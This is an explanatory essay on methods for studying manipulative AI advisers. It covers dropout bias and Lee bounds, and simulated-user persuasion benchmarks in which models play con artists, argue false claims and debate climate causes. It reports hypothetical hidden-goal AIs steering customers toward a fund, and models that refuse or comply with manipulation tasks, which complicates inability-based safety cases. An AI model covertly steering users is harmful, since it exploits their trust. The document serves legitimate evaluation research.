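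Attrition, the loss of participants between sessions, was heavy in Talk2AI. In their results paper, Carrillo and colleagues report inviting 2,545 people, of whom 814 completed all four conversations and 770 passed the quality checks. The description of the data gives the same figures but adds that 2,644 people registered, 99 more than the number invited. It calls the 2,545 an "initial invitation", so the recruitment company may have invited more people later, or some people may have registered twice. The discrepancy barely affects the completion rate, which is 32 per cent of those invited or 31 per cent of those registered.

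The website's records imply that many people dropped out before their first conversation or soon after it. The site logged 5,214 conversations, and the 814 finishers account for at least 3,256 of them, which leaves at most 1,958 for the other 1,830 registrants, or about one each. People who never talked to the AI can't have left because of anything it said, so losing them makes the sample less typical of Italian adults without distorting a comparison between AIs. People who left after one conversation are more of a concern. The public data cover only the final 770 participants, so other researchers can't use them to check how the people who left differed.

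Better pay and reminders probably reduce dropout. In the five-day trial, participants earned $20 an hour, received up to three reminders per session and got a $4 bonus for finishing. Of the 1,107 people who completed the first session, 999 completed the fifth.

Dropout can create a trend in average ratings even when no individual's rating changes. Suppose half of an adviser's customers rate their trust at 70 and half at 40, for an average of 55. If half of those who gave 40 then leave, the average rises to 60. Researchers should therefore compare each person's later ratings with their earlier ones, not just compare the averages from each session.

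A more serious bias arises if people leave because they notice the manipulation. Out of 100 customers of the fund-selling AI, 80 might suspect nothing and become 12 points keener on the fund, while 20 notice the manipulation and don't change. The true average change is 9.6 points, but if all 20 leave, the researcher records 12. The study can also underestimate the change, because a customer whom the AI has fully convinced may buy the fund and see no reason to come back.

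### Lee bounds

David Lee, an economist, published a method in 2009 for estimating how much unequal dropout could distort a result. The researcher removes people from the group with less dropout until both groups have kept the same share of their members. She doesn't know which people to remove, so she calculates the result twice, once without the group's highest scorers and once without its lowest.

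Suppose that each group starts with 100 people. With the hidden-goal AI, 72 finish, and their ratings rise by 12 points on average. With the no-goal AI, 90 finish, and theirs rise by two. The apparent effect is 10 points. To equalise the groups, the researcher has to remove 18 of the 90 no-goal finishers. If ratings vary about as much as in Shen and colleagues' study, the results would be roughly:

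| No-goal finishers removed | Average change of the remaining 72 | Effect of the hidden goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 (all 90) | 10.0 |
| The 18 whose ratings rose least | 9.8 | 2.2 |
| The 18 whose ratings rose most | −5.8 | 17.8 |

The effect is between about two and 18 points, before allowing for sampling error. It applies only to people who would have stayed with either AI, so it excludes the customers whom the hidden-goal AI drove away. The range is wide because dropout differed by 18 percentage points between the groups. It would be narrow if both groups had lost nearly the same share, even a large one.

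Lee's method assumes that the hidden goal may drive some people away or persuade some to stay, but not both. A study with opposite goals can easily violate this assumption. The selling adviser may drive away people who dislike the fund, while the savings adviser drives away people who like it. In the earlier example, both groups would lose 20 people out of 100, and the steering effect would appear to be 12 points instead of 9.6. Because the dropout rates are equal, the method would remove nobody and would not reveal the error.

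For the same reason, equal dropout rates are only partly reassuring. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues found no significant difference in dropout between their three groups, but groups can lose the same number of people for different reasons.

The best remedy for dropout is to keep people in the study after they stop using the AI. Researchers can pay customers for the final survey even if they stopped talking to the adviser after the second session, and analyze everyone in the group to which they were randomly assigned. How many people quit, and why, is also a result, since quitting is one way to resist a manipulative adviser. Customers who quit will also reduce the average effect, as they would for a real product.

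### Simulated users

Simulated users avoid both problems. A researcher can copy a conversation, ask the copy to rate the fund, and continue the original unaffected by the question. She can also simulate thousands of two-week relationships in an afternoon, including some that it would be wrong to subject people to. But the results may not predict what would happen with people.

*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) compared nine automated ways of measuring persuasion on the same 15 language models. In one, the model tried to persuade a simulated person to eat less meat. In others, it played a con artist asking for money, argued for a false claim or rewrote a text to make it more persuasive. Seven of the nine methods needed a simulated listener, and GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, played the listener in all seven.

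Seven different models ranked first on at least one method. Across the eight methods that gave repeatable results, the average rank correlation between methods was 0.25, and correcting for random error raised it only to 0.29. Among the five models that the researchers accessed through the providers' systems, which included the most capable ones, the average correlation was zero. A developer could therefore find that its newest model ranks low on one test and high on another.

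One reason is that some models refuse to manipulate. Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, refused every game in which it had to trick another model into saying a codeword. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol, from OpenAI, to argue for false claims, it corrected the claim in 64 per cent of its paragraphs. But when it argued as instructed, it convinced the listener 91 per cent of the time, compared with a median of 63 per cent across the models. A low score can therefore mean that a model is unwilling to manipulate rather than unable to, and anyone making a safety case based on inability needs to know which. Refusals are only part of the explanation, because leaving them out raised the average correlation only to 0.34.

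Results also depend on the choice of simulated user. The meat test used two personas, one easy to persuade and one hard, and the 15 models ranked in somewhat opposite orders on the two (a correlation of −0.30). In two other tests, replacing GPT-4.1 mini with a Claude model as the simulated user gave fairly similar rankings, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.83. Dementaviciute and colleagues warn that people may respond differently from simulated users. No test lasted more than 15 rounds, so none measured gradual influence.

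Another difficulty with longer simulations is that the persuader may change its own position. In *To Manipulate or Not*, Siahkamari, Nguyen and MacNeil (2026) ran 480 debates of 20 rounds between two AI participants, each played by GPT-6 Luna or Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. One participant had instructions to argue that climate change is mainly human-caused, to argue that it is mainly natural, or to stay neutral. The other, the listener, had no assigned view. Both repeatedly rated their own position from 0 (natural causes) to 6 (human causes).

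| Persuader's assigned view | Persuader, before and after | Listener, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Human causes | 5.94 to 5.16 | 5.28 to 5.02 |
| Natural causes | 2.59 to 3.89 | 5.33 to 4.81 |

Because the persuaders had opposite goals, half the difference between these averages measures the steering effect. Listeners' scores fell by 0.26 points with one goal and by 0.52 with the other, so the effect is (−0.26 − (−0.52)) / 2 = 0.13 points on a scale that spans six points. The drift common to both groups was three times as large, at 0.39 points towards natural causes. The persuaders themselves moved 0.78 and 1.30 points away from the views they were supposed to defend.

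When Luna played both persuader and listener, the average gap between them shrank from 1.47 points to 0.21. The persuader moved 1.23 points toward the listener's position, while the listener moved only 0.11, so the smaller gap does not show successful persuasion. The gap widened when the two participants were different models. Adding an instruction to manipulate had no consistent effect. The results come from two models and one subject, and Luna's listeners started so close to 6 that they had almost no room to rise.

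Siahkamari and colleagues also recorded whether each participant accepted, rejected or ignored the other's latest argument. Listeners accepted 90 per cent of the arguments, yet a position calculated from these responses matched their own rating only about a third of the time. Counting each accepted argument as a change of mind would give a badly wrong estimate of how far the listeners had moved.

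Simulated users are still useful for preparing a study with people. Researchers can use them to check that an adviser pursues its goal for all five sessions, and discard versions that stop doing so partway through. Finding out whether simulated steering effects predict real ones would require testing many versions of an adviser on both simulated users and people, then comparing the rankings. Fifteen versions would be too few, because a rank correlation based on 15 items has a standard error of about 0.27 when the true correlation is near zero. A simulation with no predictive value could therefore show a correlation of 0.4 by chance.
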